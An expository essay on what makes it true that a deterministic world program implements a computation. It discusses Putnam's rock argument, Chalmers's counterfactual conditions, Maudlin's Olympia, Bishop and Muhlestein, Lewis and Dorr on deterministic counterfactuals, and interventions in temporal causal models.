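# Counterfactual support for computations in deterministic world hypotheses

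## What a deterministic world program fixes, and what it leaves open

When philosophers and computer scientists say that a physical system runs a computation, they usually mean more than that it passed through a certain series of states. A calculator that shows 9 after someone keys in 3 × 3 counts as multiplying partly because it would have shown 20 if they had keyed in 4 × 5. The claim about 4 × 5 is a counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

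Under some hypotheses about the world, it is not obvious what could make such statements true or false. A hypothesis can be a complete deterministic program, which starts from one state and produces one course of events. If nobody keys in 4 × 5 in that course of events, nothing in it makes "it would have shown 20" true or false. People have worked on this problem in the philosophy of computation, the theory of causal models, and agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers.

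### Worlds as programs

A world program is a deterministic program that serves as a complete hypothesis about the world. It consists of a transition rule F, which takes a total state of the world and returns the next one, and a starting state s₀. Running the program gives the sequence s₀, F(s₀), F(F(s₀)), and so on, which is called the program's history. The program takes no input and uses no random numbers, so every run gives the same history. The starting state is as much a part of the hypothesis as the rule is, because the rule alone is compatible with many histories. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) accordingly held that a theory of the whole universe should include its initial conditions.

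*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) applies the same picture to choice. It treats the physical universe as a program that runs the decision-maker's algorithm as a subroutine, and the decision-maker has preferences about how that program executes. A decision-maker who does not know which program the universe corresponds to has to consider a list of them.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the best-known scheme for weighing hypotheses of this general kind. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it, the scheme gives each hypothesis ν in a very broad class the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν on some reference machine. It then updates these weights on the evidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disputes that such a prior is truly universal, but the problem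 of counterfactuals arises for any reasoner who compares world programs by how well they fit the reasoner's observations.

Standard Solomonoff induction uses hypotheses that predict the reasoner's own stream of observations, so the reasoner can compare them with evidence directly. A world program describes cells, particles or fields from no particular point of view, so comparing it with what someone has seen takes an extra step. Hutter's solution was to add a specification of the observer's location to the theory of the universe, and he called the combination a complete theory of everything.

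The step is harder for an embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world it forms hypotheses about. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, carrying out each step of the agent's algorithm through its own state transitions. A correct world program for such an environment therefore has the agent's thinking somewhere in its history. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that an artificial general intelligence would presumably need to know this about itself, since the laws of physics govern its computations too.

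One way to connect the two descriptions is to give each hypothesis a bridge rule that translates the physical quantities into the reasoner's observations. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained why she distrusts this approach. The translation from quantum fields to a camera's pixels is enormously complicated, so a hypothesis that includes it is no longer simple, even if its physics is. Also, when hypotheses are about pixels, "ordinary physics, except that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, so a reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses has to take it seriously whenever someone covers the camera.

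Kosoy instead proposes that the reasoner search the world program for its own source code. If that code runs somewhere in the world with certain inputs, the reasoner should expect to observe those inputs under that hypothesis. If the code runs nowhere, the reasoner does not exist in that world and can more or less ignore it. But the search requires a criterion for when part of a world runs a given piece of code.

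### Implementation maps and counterfactual support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the search for such a criterion the problem of computational implementation, and distinguishes it from the problem of computational modelling. Being able to simulate a river on a computer doesn't mean the river computes anything. The distinction is easy to lose here because, in a trivial sense, a world runs the program that correctly describes it. The interesting question is whether other computations, such as a multiplication or a reasoner's source code, run inside that world.

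Most answers start from an implementation map, a function that assigns states of the computation to states of the world. The world's transitions are meant to mirror the computation's under this map. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea to papers by Hilary Putnam from the 1960s. The map may send many world states to one computational state, as when a vast number of slightly different voltages in a chip all count as "1".

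*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026), a paper about computing with physical and neuromorphic (brain-like) hardware, puts the mirroring condition in one line. Let F be the world's transition rule, G the computation's transition rule, Π the implementation map, and U a set of world states. The world implements the computation on U when

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)) for every x in U.

The left-hand side advances the world one step and then applies the map to the result. The right-hand side applies the map first and then advances the computation one step. The condition holds when both sides give the same computational state.

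The strength of the condition depends on which states U contains. If U contains only the states that occur in the history, the condition covers only the transitions that actually took place. This corresponds to a material conditional, so "if the system is in state p, it goes into state q" is true whenever the system is never in p. If U also contains states that the system never enters, the mirroring must hold there too, and a world that meets the condition has counterfactual support for the computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, insisted on this stronger reading in reply to Putnam, who had argued that the weaker one lets an ordinary rock implement practically anything.

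The stronger reading fits ordinary usage well. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a process does not implement multiplication just because it can be matched to 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion. The mapping must cover all inputs, including what the process would have output for inputs that nobody supplied.

### Three toy worlds

Three small worlds are enough to show the problem. Each has three cells, a, b and c, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A state lists the values of a, b and c in that order. All three worlds start in state (1,1,0), and their transition rules leave a and b unchanged. The rules differ only in how they set c.

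In the gate world, c becomes "a AND b", which is 1 if both a and b are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the wire world, c becomes a copy of a, regardless of b. In the playback world, c becomes 1 whatever the other cells contain, as if replaying a recording of a gate's output.

All of these worlds start in the state (1,1,0), move to (1,1,1) after one step, and stay there because each of the three rules sets c to 1 again. Their histories are therefore identical however long they run, even though the rules give different values for c when a and b hold other values.

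| a, b | Gate world (a AND b) | Wire world (a) | Playback world (1) | Occurs in the history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rows that match AND | 4 | 3 | 1 | |

The mirroring condition gives the same result. Suppose the computation is a conjunction step, which sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, x AND y), and the implementation map reads a as x, b as y and c as z. The history visits two of the eight possible states. If U contains only those two, all three worlds implement conjunction, but if U contains all eight, only the gate world does. The wire world fails on the two states in which a is 1 and b is 0, and the playback world fails on the six in which a and b are not both 1.

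So the gate world seems to compute a conjunction and the playback world seems not to, even though the same events happen in both. The difference between them lies in three rows of a table that no event fills in. A table of this shape can be filled in sixteen ways, and the history rules out the eight with a 0 in the bottom row, because c turns to 1. The other eight remain possible, because each of the three missing rows could be 0 or 1.

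The toy worlds exaggerate this a little because their inputs never change. If a and b varied over time, the history would contain more of the table's rows. But the table for multiplying two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ rows, and any real multiplier will compute only a tiny fraction of them before it wears out.

### Text, function and output

The gate world hypothesis consists of the rule "a AND b" together with the starting state (1,1,0). Anyone can apply the rule to a = 1 and b = 0 and get 0, but applying it to (1,0,0) means running a different world program, one that the hypothesis excludes as a description of the actual world. Someone who argues that the rule already supplies the missing rows therefore needs a reason to count the result of that other run as a fact about the run from (1,1,0).

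It also matters whether the reply relies on the program's text, its function or its output. The text is the instructions as written, the function assigns a result to each possible input, and the output is the result of one particular run. On zeros and ones, "a AND b", "a times b" and "the smaller of a and b" are different texts for the same function. The texts "a AND b" and "a" compute different functions, but both output 1 when a and b are both 1.

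These distinctions apply much more neatly to a transition rule, which has inputs, than to a whole world program, which has none. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, calls programs without parameters constant programs and observes that their code alone determines their output. The table for the function that a constant program computes has a single row, which is the output. As whole programs, the gate, wire and playback worlds therefore compute the same function and differ only in their texts. The table above describes the part of each text that sets c, after someone has cut that part out of the program and treated a and b as its inputs.

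Nesov's example is a world program that calls a second program, the agent, whose decision affects the result. The calls are not open inputs for that decision, because the agent is also a constant program. A programmer can replace the calls with the agent's code, and then no part of the world program can be singled out as the variable under the agent's control. Nesov concluded that the world's dependence on the decision should not be part of the problem statement, and that the agent has to reconstruct it from the definitions of the two programs.

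Compilers routinely simplify programs by constant folding. If two cells hold 1 throughout a run, the compiler may replace "a AND b" with "1". Doing this to the gate world produces the playback world. The history stays the same, but three rows of the table change from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks that the gate world computes a conjunction and the playback world does not has to explain why an edit that changes nothing that happens should make the difference.

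Work on causal models takes the program's text into account from the outset. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four inputs, each set to 0 by a constant function. Two gates compare the inputs in pairs and a third compares their results, and every gate returns 1 when its two inputs agree. The model has exactly one run, in which all three gates return 1. The other fifteen combinations of inputs never occur, but the model still determines what the gates would return for them, because it specifies a mechanism for each variable and not just a value. On the paper's account, an implementation has to preserve the hypothetical statements that these mechanisms make true, as well as the statements about the actual run.

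Their method, intervention, is the first candidate source of the missing rows. An intervention sets a variable of the world program to a chosen value, overriding the rule that would have set it, and runs the rest unchanged. The second candidate is a logical counterfactual, which leaves a and b at 1 and supposes that the fixed computation "1 AND 1" had the output 0. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of logically impossible supposition a counterpossible in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

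## Why the actual history cannot show that a computation is running

A world's history and a run of a computation are both sequences of states. The simplest test of whether the world runs the computation would be to pair the two sequences and see whether they match. Putnam argues in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that even a rock passes this test, and Chalmers goes through the argument step by step before answering it.

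### Pairing a history with a run

Putnam starts with a physical system that is never in exactly the same total state twice. He thinks every ordinary object qualifies, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks constantly reach it. Chalmers suspects there are exceptions but accepts the premise, since a proof that covered only non-repeating systems would still be a strong result.

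The other ingredient is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states. A slightly richer one has two cells, x and y, which each hold 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old values of x and y differed and 0 if they were equal. Its four states are A (x = 0, y = 1), B (1, 1), C (1, 0) and D (0, 0). The rule sends A to B, B to C, C back to A, and D to itself. A run that starts in A therefore has the states A, B, C, A in its first four ticks and never reaches D.

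Now suppose a rock lies on a table for four minutes. Let r₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No total state recurs, so these sets do not overlap. Putnam pairs the sets, in order, with the states in the automaton's run, and these pairs make up the implementation map. Since A occurs twice in the run, the map sends both r₁ and r₄ to A.

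| Minute | Rock | Two-cell automaton | Automaton that alternates between P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | A | P |
| 2 | r₂ | B | Q |
| 3 | r₃ | C | P |
| 4 | r₄ | A | Q |

Under this map the rock goes from an A-state to a B-state to a C-state and back to an A-state, as the rule requires. The last column maps the same four minutes onto a different automaton equally well. The construction uses only the fact that the rock's states were distinct, so it works for any non-repeating system, any automaton of this kind and any length of time.

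Chalmers does not object that "r₁ or r₄" is an artificial state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states vary over time. The minutes only pick out groups of physical states, and the members of each group do not change over time.

The construction carries over to world programs with little change. A deterministic world that repeats a total state cycles from then on, and the three toy worlds settle after one step, so their histories match very few runs. But if each had an extra cell that counted ticks, all three would implement every run of every such automaton, including runs unrelated to conjunction.

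### Conditions on states that never occur

Chalmers requires what he calls strong conditionals, which are counterfactual claims of the form "if the rock were in state p, however it got there, it would go into state q." The map must also cover all of the automaton's states, and a strong conditional must hold for every transition in the automaton's rule.

Putnam's rock fails in two ways. First, its actual transitions were unreliable, because a slightly different draught in the second minute might have pushed it into a state outside r₃. Putnam argued that the earlier state determines the later one, but his argument relies on information about what reached the rock from outside during the later interval, which Chalmers regards as illegitimate. Second, the automaton's rule takes D to D, but the map assigns no rock state to D. Someone could label an unused rock state D, but there would be no reason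 to expect another D-state to follow it. The clause about unvisited states would therefore rule out the map even if the transitions that did occur were perfectly reliable.

For a complete world program, the two failures are nearly the same, because a world has no surroundings that could disturb it. Putting the same rock in a different draught would change the total state of the world, and the history does not include that state either.

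Putnam anticipated the demand that the rock would not have gone into state b if it had not been in state a. He objected that such counterfactuals depend on how similar other possible worlds are to the actual one, which is vague. Chalmers answers that his own conditionals don't depend on comparing worlds. Each one is true if all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in state p lead to state q, just as a law of nature holds in all circumstances. On this view, the criterion needs a rule that covers the unvisited states, regardless of which of them is closest to what happened.

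Chalmers then concedes that this is easy to satisfy. Suppose a system contains a clock that reliably moves through a series of different states and a dial that stays wherever someone puts it. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial. The dial is at 1 during the actual run, and we map the successive clock states with the dial at 1 to A, B, C, A and so on. We map every state with the dial at 2 to D. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have been in D and would have stayed there, as the rule requires. This mapping makes all the strong conditionals true, provided that the clock never runs out of states. Chalmers uses the same method to show that every system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs.

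Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting, because each state leads to a single fixed sequence of later states. Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a part that records all its inputs, there is a mapping under which it implements the second. He calls this result counterintuitive but does not dispute it.

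Chalmers's remedy is to require structure inside the states. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of substates, and a rule determines how each new substate depends on the old ones. To implement the automaton, a physical system must realize each substate in a separate region, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of substates. This requirement matters most for world programs because they take no inputs, and Chalmers points out that Putnam's method still fails for a combinatorial-state automaton without inputs.

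The clock and dial no longer work for the two-cell automaton, because x and y both change during the run and the dial never moves, so it can't be the region for either of them. Two clocks can reproduce the run A, B, C, A if the first four states of the first clock stand for x = 0, 1, 1, 0 and those of the second stand for y = 1, 1, 0, 1. But if the first clock were in its first state while the second was in its third, x and y would both be 0, which is D. The automaton would stay in D, whereas the clocks would move on to x = 1 and y = 1, which is B. This combination, which never occurred in the run, shows that the clocks don't depend on each other as the automaton's cells do.

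Some false implementations remain. Chalmers describes a system in which every component stores the complete previous state of all the components, so that each can respond to everything that has happened. With three components, the system triples in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. He thinks it should not count as an implementation and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. This requirement would involve something like a distinction between natural and unnatural mechanisms, although he declined to draw such a distinction for states.

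The stronger conditions also do not always single out one computation. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electronic gate with two inputs. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, 0–2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise. This is an AND gate if "1" means more than 5 volts, and an OR gate if "1" means more than 2.5 volts. Both descriptions hold for all possible inputs. So requiring a mapping to cover transitions that never occur can rule out Putnam's rock and still leave two valid implementation maps.

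### Parts that do nothing

The demand for counterfactuals has the odd consequence that parts of a system that never do anything can determine what it computes. Bishop (2002) based an argument against Chalmers on this consequence in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

Bishop begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a brake holds it still. The wheel's state table branches at every position because the next position depends on the brake. If we know in advance that the brake will stay off, we can remove the branches, and the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter could go through a matching sequence. We can remove the branches from any program in the same way if we know its input in advance. Bishop therefore claims only that any open physical system can reproduce the trace of one particular run, which is weaker than Putnam's claim.

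Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square and reports its colour. He assumes that the robot runs a program of the kind Chalmers thinks sufficient for experience, and that it does experience red. At each branch in the run, Bishop deletes a sequence of transitions that the robot does not enter, until the robot can follow only one sequence of states. Every robot in the series goes through the same states and gives the same report. If the last one experiences nothing, then deleting transitions that were never used must have made the experience fade or stop. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience. But a rock can reproduce the last robot's states under Putnam's map, so if running a program were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences too. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that experience depends on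 running a program.

Bishop's deletions resemble the constant folding that turns the gate world into the playback world. Thirteen years earlier, in *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) had worked in the opposite direction, starting with the bare run and then adding the counterfactuals.

Maudlin looks for the machine that could run a given program with the least activity. He starts with an ordinary machine called Klara, which runs the program and stores its data in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He notes what Klara does to the troughs on one run, then lines up the troughs it visited in the order it visited them. If Klara visited a trough twice, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe. A simple arm can then sweep along the line and fill or empty each trough as Klara did. The arm does this whatever the troughs contain, so Maudlin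 says that on its own it computes nothing more interesting than a constant function.

Next Maudlin puts a float in each trough, set at the water level that the original run would produce there. A chain connects each float to a block of wood that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state Klara was in at that step. If the water in a trough is at a different level, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. It behaves as the program requires for any contents of the troughs, so it runs the program and supports its counterfactuals. But when the troughs contain the original data, the arm sweeps along as before and none of the copies moves.

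The counterfactuals can now disappear without any change in what happens. Maudlin imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the copy if a float ever released it. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. In both cases Olympia no longer runs the program, even though the arm sweeps exactly as before.

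Maudlin concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that running a suitable program is sufficient for a conscious experience, that an experience requires some nontrivial computation, and that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in that period. He keeps the third claim and rejects the computational theory of consciousness.

Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the possible objection that the activity is different because different counterfactuals are true of it. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although other shots would now go differently.

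*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (Chrisley 2006) summarizes Bishop's conclusion as follows: on such a theory, two states could feel different while differing only in non-physical, counterfactual properties. "Non-physical" seems too strong, because removing a pin is a physical change, and so is hanging a piece of metal between two gears. Maudlin says that the counterfactuals depend on the entire physical state of the system, and his point is that they can change while the activity stays the same.

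### What the replies give up

In a reply on his website, Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that Bishop's gradual transformation is possible, but thinks that the deletions would also destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states, bit by bit. Bishop modelled his argument on one of Chalmers's, in which someone replaces a brain's parts while its cognitive states remain intact, and his argument likewise requires the robot's states to remain intact. Bishop had pointed out that a robot with a broken camera link would also ignore its surroundings, without any change to its program. Chalmers answers that a blind system, unlike a clockwork one, still has internal processes that would respond differently to different signals.

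Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that experience depends only on current activity. Chalmers accepts that it is hard to see how a mere disposition could affect experience, but says the same is true of any physical property. That makes dispositions and activity equally puzzling without explaining how either could affect experience, and a reader troubled by Maudlin's piece of metal will probably remain troubled.

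Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both the computational theory and the dependence on activity. On his account, computational activity consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, and needs no idle extra structure. A system can therefore implement a program on some inputs and not on others, which gives up the requirement that an implementation cover all possible inputs. If inputs were counted one at a time, even the playback world would implement conjunction when a and b are both 1, so an account like Klein's has to say which dispositions of the active parts exclude such cases. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt does not rescue computational theories from Maudlin's and Bishop's objections.

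Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, sides with the critics but changes the example so that no part is idle. He imagines an emulated brain running on an array of cells. Each cell switches its light on or off according to its neighbours' lights. All random numbers come from a fixed table, so the same input always produces the same run. The experimenters film one run, reset the array, and project the film onto it while it repeats the run. Every cell receives the signals it would have received anyway and processes them normally. But a cell can no longer signal "off" while the film lights it, so the array would fail on a different input.

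A device that switches off the projector whenever the input changes would restore the counterfactuals. A promise by the experimenters to switch it off before changing the input would apparently restore them too, and Muhlestein thinks it absurd that Woody's consciousness should depend on whether they keep their word. If counterfactuals were not required, Maudlin's bare arm and Putnam's rock would count as conscious, so he rejects the computational account of consciousness instead. He must then accept that a system could answer every question about its experiences just as a conscious person would, without having any experiences.

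### Experience and computation

All of these arguments assume that unused parts cannot affect how something feels at a given moment. There is much less reason to assume that unused parts cannot affect what a system computes. A calculator with a broken 4 key does not multiply properly, even if its owner only ever works out 3 × 3. The ability to compute a function is like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody drops it.

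Maudlin's argument depends on the counterfactual view of computation. He needs it to say that the arm alone does not run the program, that Olympia does, and that the metal between the gears stops Olympia from running it. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) also notes that he presupposes suitable counterfactual requirements are enough to prevent trivial implementations. Anyone who accepts his argument about consciousness can therefore keep Chalmers's criterion for computation, and only that criterion matters for deciding which programs a world runs.

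Muhlestein considers a related objection, that his argument would cast doubt on whether a machine can multiply 6 by 7. He dismisses it because everyone agrees that the machine outputs 42, whereas the presence of experience is in dispute. But a recording can output 42 too, without multiplying anything. With the projector on, his array gives the right output but does not meet the criterion for running the program. This is mysterious only if a feeling is also supposed to vanish when the projector is turned on.

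The criterion still has the awkward consequence that it is impossible to tell whether a computation is running by looking only at the active parts. The same sweep of the arm is part of an execution of the program if the gears are clear, but not if they are obstructed. Maudlin notes that people exercise a capacity such as intelligence in particular acts, and that moving the pieces of metal a few centimetres would turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one. Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, thinks that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Someone can use "computation" for the actual events alone, but then needs another way to exclude Putnam's rock.

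In the examples of Bishop, Maudlin and Muhlestein, it is fairly clear which counterfactuals are true. People can see the metal between Olympia's gears, and experience with other machines has taught them enough mechanics to know that the gears would jam. For a complete world hypothesis, there are no other worlds to learn from. Its history would include the piece of metal, but what the gears would do in a state that never occurs depends on the laws, which the hypothesis is also supposed to supply. The gate and playback worlds even have the same complete state as each other at every moment.

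To settle which computations are running, a world hypothesis must therefore do more than produce the right history. For each unvisited state x that the criterion covers, the hypothesis must determine whether the world would go from x to a state that the map pairs with the computation's next state. It must also treat parts of the world as separate components, so that these unvisited states include combinations of component states that never occurred together. The demand is especially large for a reasoner that searches a world program for its own source code, because the code specifies a response to every observation the reasoner could receive, but the history contains only the observations it did receive.

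## Interventions on a world program

One counterfactual claim about the gate world is that c would have been 0 at step 6 if b had been 0 at step 5. In the actual history, b is 1 at every step because it starts at 1 and the rule never changes it. A history in which b is 0 at step 5 must therefore start in a different state or break the rule at some step. The hypothesis includes both the starting state and the rule, so the supposition contradicts it either way.

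### A broken law or a different past

A general version of this puzzle arises for counterfactuals in any deterministic world. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) gives the example of someone who could have blinked again while reading a sentence. If she had blinked again, the distant past and the laws of nature would presumably have been the same. Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true. But if determinism holds, the distant past and the laws entail everything that happens, including that she did not blink again. So if she had blinked again, she would not have blinked again.

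Dorr denies that counterfactuals about deterministic worlds are all trivial, because people easily work out what would happen in simple worlds of billiard balls or dominoes, and they reason in much the same way whether or not the world is deterministic. He also sees little hope in rejecting the principle that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. The argument needs this principle only for finitely many premises and possible suppositions, and the known counterexamples lie outside those limits. So either the laws or the past would have been different.

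David Lewis held that history would have been exactly the same until just before the blink. Then a "small miracle", a local exception to a law, would have occurred, probably somewhere in the reader's head. Everything after the miracle would have followed the laws again, and the blink would have been one of the results.

This view depends on a theory of which possible worlds count as similar to ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that Lewis first relied on an intuitive notion of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected that if Richard Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than one after a nuclear war.

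Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness between worlds. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of law, the second is to match our history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. The short circuit would require an extra small violation and achieve only an approximate match with our future, so the world with the war is closer.

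Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ slightly. Lewis had doubted that this could work, because small differences between deterministic worlds quickly grow into large ones. Dorr answers that our best deterministic theories are continuous, which means that for any period T and any tolerance ε, every starting state close enough to the actual one leads to a history that stays within ε of the actual history until T. We can therefore find lawful worlds whose pasts are as close to ours as we like. The growth of small differences then helps Dorr's account, because worlds that are almost identical until just before the blink can differ greatly afterwards.

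It is still possible that none of these worlds contains a blink, but Dorr thinks this extremely unlikely. He appeals to a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the present large-scale state of a system, its large-scale future is approximately independent of its large-scale past. If so, some lawful worlds match our past closely and then have all the air in a room rush into one corner, and many other unlikely events are possible in the same way. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but Dorr points out that physicists use it to derive very accurate equations. His view also has the odd consequence that if the reader had blinked, the state of the universe a million years ago would have been different, because that state and the laws together entailed that she would not blink.

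### Overriding a step or changing the start

In a program, Lewis's small miracle corresponds to an override. We run the gate world normally up to step 5, set b to 0, and let the rule continue from there. Dorr's slightly different past corresponds to a different starting state, from which the unchanged rule leads to b = 0 at step 5.

The override and the different starting state both make c 0 at step 6, but the earlier steps differ. With the override, c is 1 from step 1 to step 5, as in the actual history. With a different starting state, b has to be 0 from the beginning, so c is 0 from step 1 onwards. Dorr had in mind a closer match with the actual past. His argument relies on tiny differences that grow, but the cells of the gate world hold only 0 or 1 and its rule amplifies nothing, so the whole difference must be there at the start. A program with a huge number of cells and a chaotic rule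 would be closer to the physical case.

A bigger problem is that there may be no suitable starting state. In the gate world, a and b never change, and after the first step c always equals a AND b. The rule therefore never leads to (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) or (1,1,0). The gate world starts in one of these states and can never return to it. In the playback world, no starting state makes c equal to 0 at step 5.

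The same thing happens in much richer worlds, such as John Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A counting argument proves that some patterns in this world have no predecessor, which is an instance of a theorem Edward Moore proved in 1962.

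Bringing the middle cell of a dead 5 × 5 block to life doesn't change the block's effect on the next step, whatever surrounds it, because the lone cell dies and brings nothing else to life. So the 2²⁵ possible patterns in a block have at most 2²⁵ − 1 different effects. A large square made of k × k of these blocks determines the next state of all its cells except those in its outermost layer. It can therefore produce at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(k²) different patterns in the inner square, which has sides of 5k − 2 cells.

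But that inner square has 2^((5k−2)²) possible patterns. Leaving out the outermost layer removes only about 20k cells, while the duplicate effects reduce the number of results by a constant factor for each of the k² blocks. When k is large enough, there are more patterns than results, so the rule cannot produce some of the patterns from any starting configuration.

The physical theories that Dorr discusses avoid this problem because they are reversible. If we reverse the motion of every particle in a state, run the laws forward, and reverse the motion again, we get an earlier state that leads to the one we started with. A world program need not be reversible.

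We could instead start the program from the supposed state. This shows what would happen next, but it leaves the supposed state without a past. An override leaves the earlier steps unchanged and works for every state, even one without a predecessor. But the resulting sequence is not a history of any program with this rule, because one transition breaks the rule. This matters little for deciding which computations are running, since Chalmers's conditionals concern what a system does after it enters a state, however it got there.

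An override also differs from Lewis's miracle, which happens shortly before the supposed event and leads to it lawfully. The override changes the event directly, so we don't have to decide which miracle would be smallest or which world is most similar. This helps with Sidney Morgenbesser's example, which Lewis admitted he could not explain. Someone declines to bet on a coin, which then comes up heads. It seems true that she would have won if she had bet on heads, although this holds fixed the outcome of the toss, which came after the supposed bet. In a model where the toss doesn't depend on the bet, overriding the bet doesn't change the toss. In a complete world program, though, her saying "heads" might disturb the air enough to change the toss, and the rerun would show whether it did.

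### One equation at one step

Causal modellers define this kind of override precisely, using structural equation models. Such a model has a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a chosen value. The standard equations do not include time steps. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, use equations that give a variable's next value from the previous values of the variables it depends on. The gate world's rule already has this form, with one equation for each cell.

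The equations in their models may allow several next values, so that a run can branch, but world programs need only the deterministic case. The intervention do(Yⁿ ← y) fixes variable Y to the value y at step n. After an intervention, the value of a variable X at step i is

- x, if the intervention sets X to x at step i;
- otherwise the result of X's equation, applied to the values at step i − 1 of the modified run.

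At step 0, variables that the intervention does not override keep their starting values. An override suspends one equation for one step, and the equation applies again at the next step. An intervention can combine several overrides at the same step or at different steps.

If we set b to 0 at step 2 of the gate world, the state at that step is (1,0,1), with c still 1 because its value comes from a and b at step 1. From step 3 on, the state is (1,0,0). The same override in the wire world and the playback world leaves c at 1. If we set a to 0, either alone or along with b, c turns to 0 in the gate world and the wire world but not in the playback world. These interventions fill every row that the history left empty in the table for c.

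We can also set all the cells at once, which puts the world in any state x we choose at step n. Its state at step n + 1 is then F(x). The mirroring condition over all possible states is therefore a condition on the results of such interventions. Interventions on single cells also produce combinations of values that never occurred, such as the state (1,0,1) above, which has no predecessor.

Gladyshev and colleagues use the definition to say when one value causes another. In the simplest case, X = x at step m is a cause of Y = y at step n if both occur in the actual run and some other value of X at step m would have prevented Y = y at step n. If the run can branch, that other value must prevent the outcome on every branch. When several variables together make up the cause, changing a smaller group of them must not be enough to prevent the outcome. The value of b at step 2 is therefore a cause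 of c being 1 at step 3 in the gate world, but not in the wire world or the playback world, even though all three histories are the same.

Gladyshev and colleagues show how to convert any linear bounded automaton into one of these models, so the models are not limited to small circuits. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) whose head cannot leave a finite stretch of the tape. For a stretch of n cells between two end markers, the model has 2n + 3 variables. The middle variable stores the machine's state, the symbol it has just written and the direction in which its head last moved. These must share one variable because a branching machine chooses them together. The other variables store the symbols to the left and right, and the equations shift the tape past the head instead of moving the head along the tape. Gladyshev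 and colleagues prove that the model accepts exactly the same inputs as the automaton.

They prove the same for Turing machines with an unlimited tape. The model then needs infinitely many variables, but each has finitely many possible values and depends on at most five variables, counting itself. They illustrate this with a machine that accepts strings in which 0s and 1s alternate. It accepts 0101, but if we set the second symbol to 0 at step 0, it rejects the input, so the second symbol was a cause of its acceptance. Interventions at later steps can represent faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory.

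The variables in these models stand for positions relative to the head, so "the cell three places to the right" can refer to different tape cells at different steps. This is easy to forget when choosing what to override.

### Holding a cell for the whole run

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* instead defines interventions directly on programs. One advantage is that a program can handle suppositions that change how many things there are. Suppose every student at an exam has a pencil, and someone claims that everyone would still have had one if five more students had come. This is certainly true if a mechanism supplied as many pencils as students, but may be false if there just happened to be enough. A program can represent either case without a fixed list of students.

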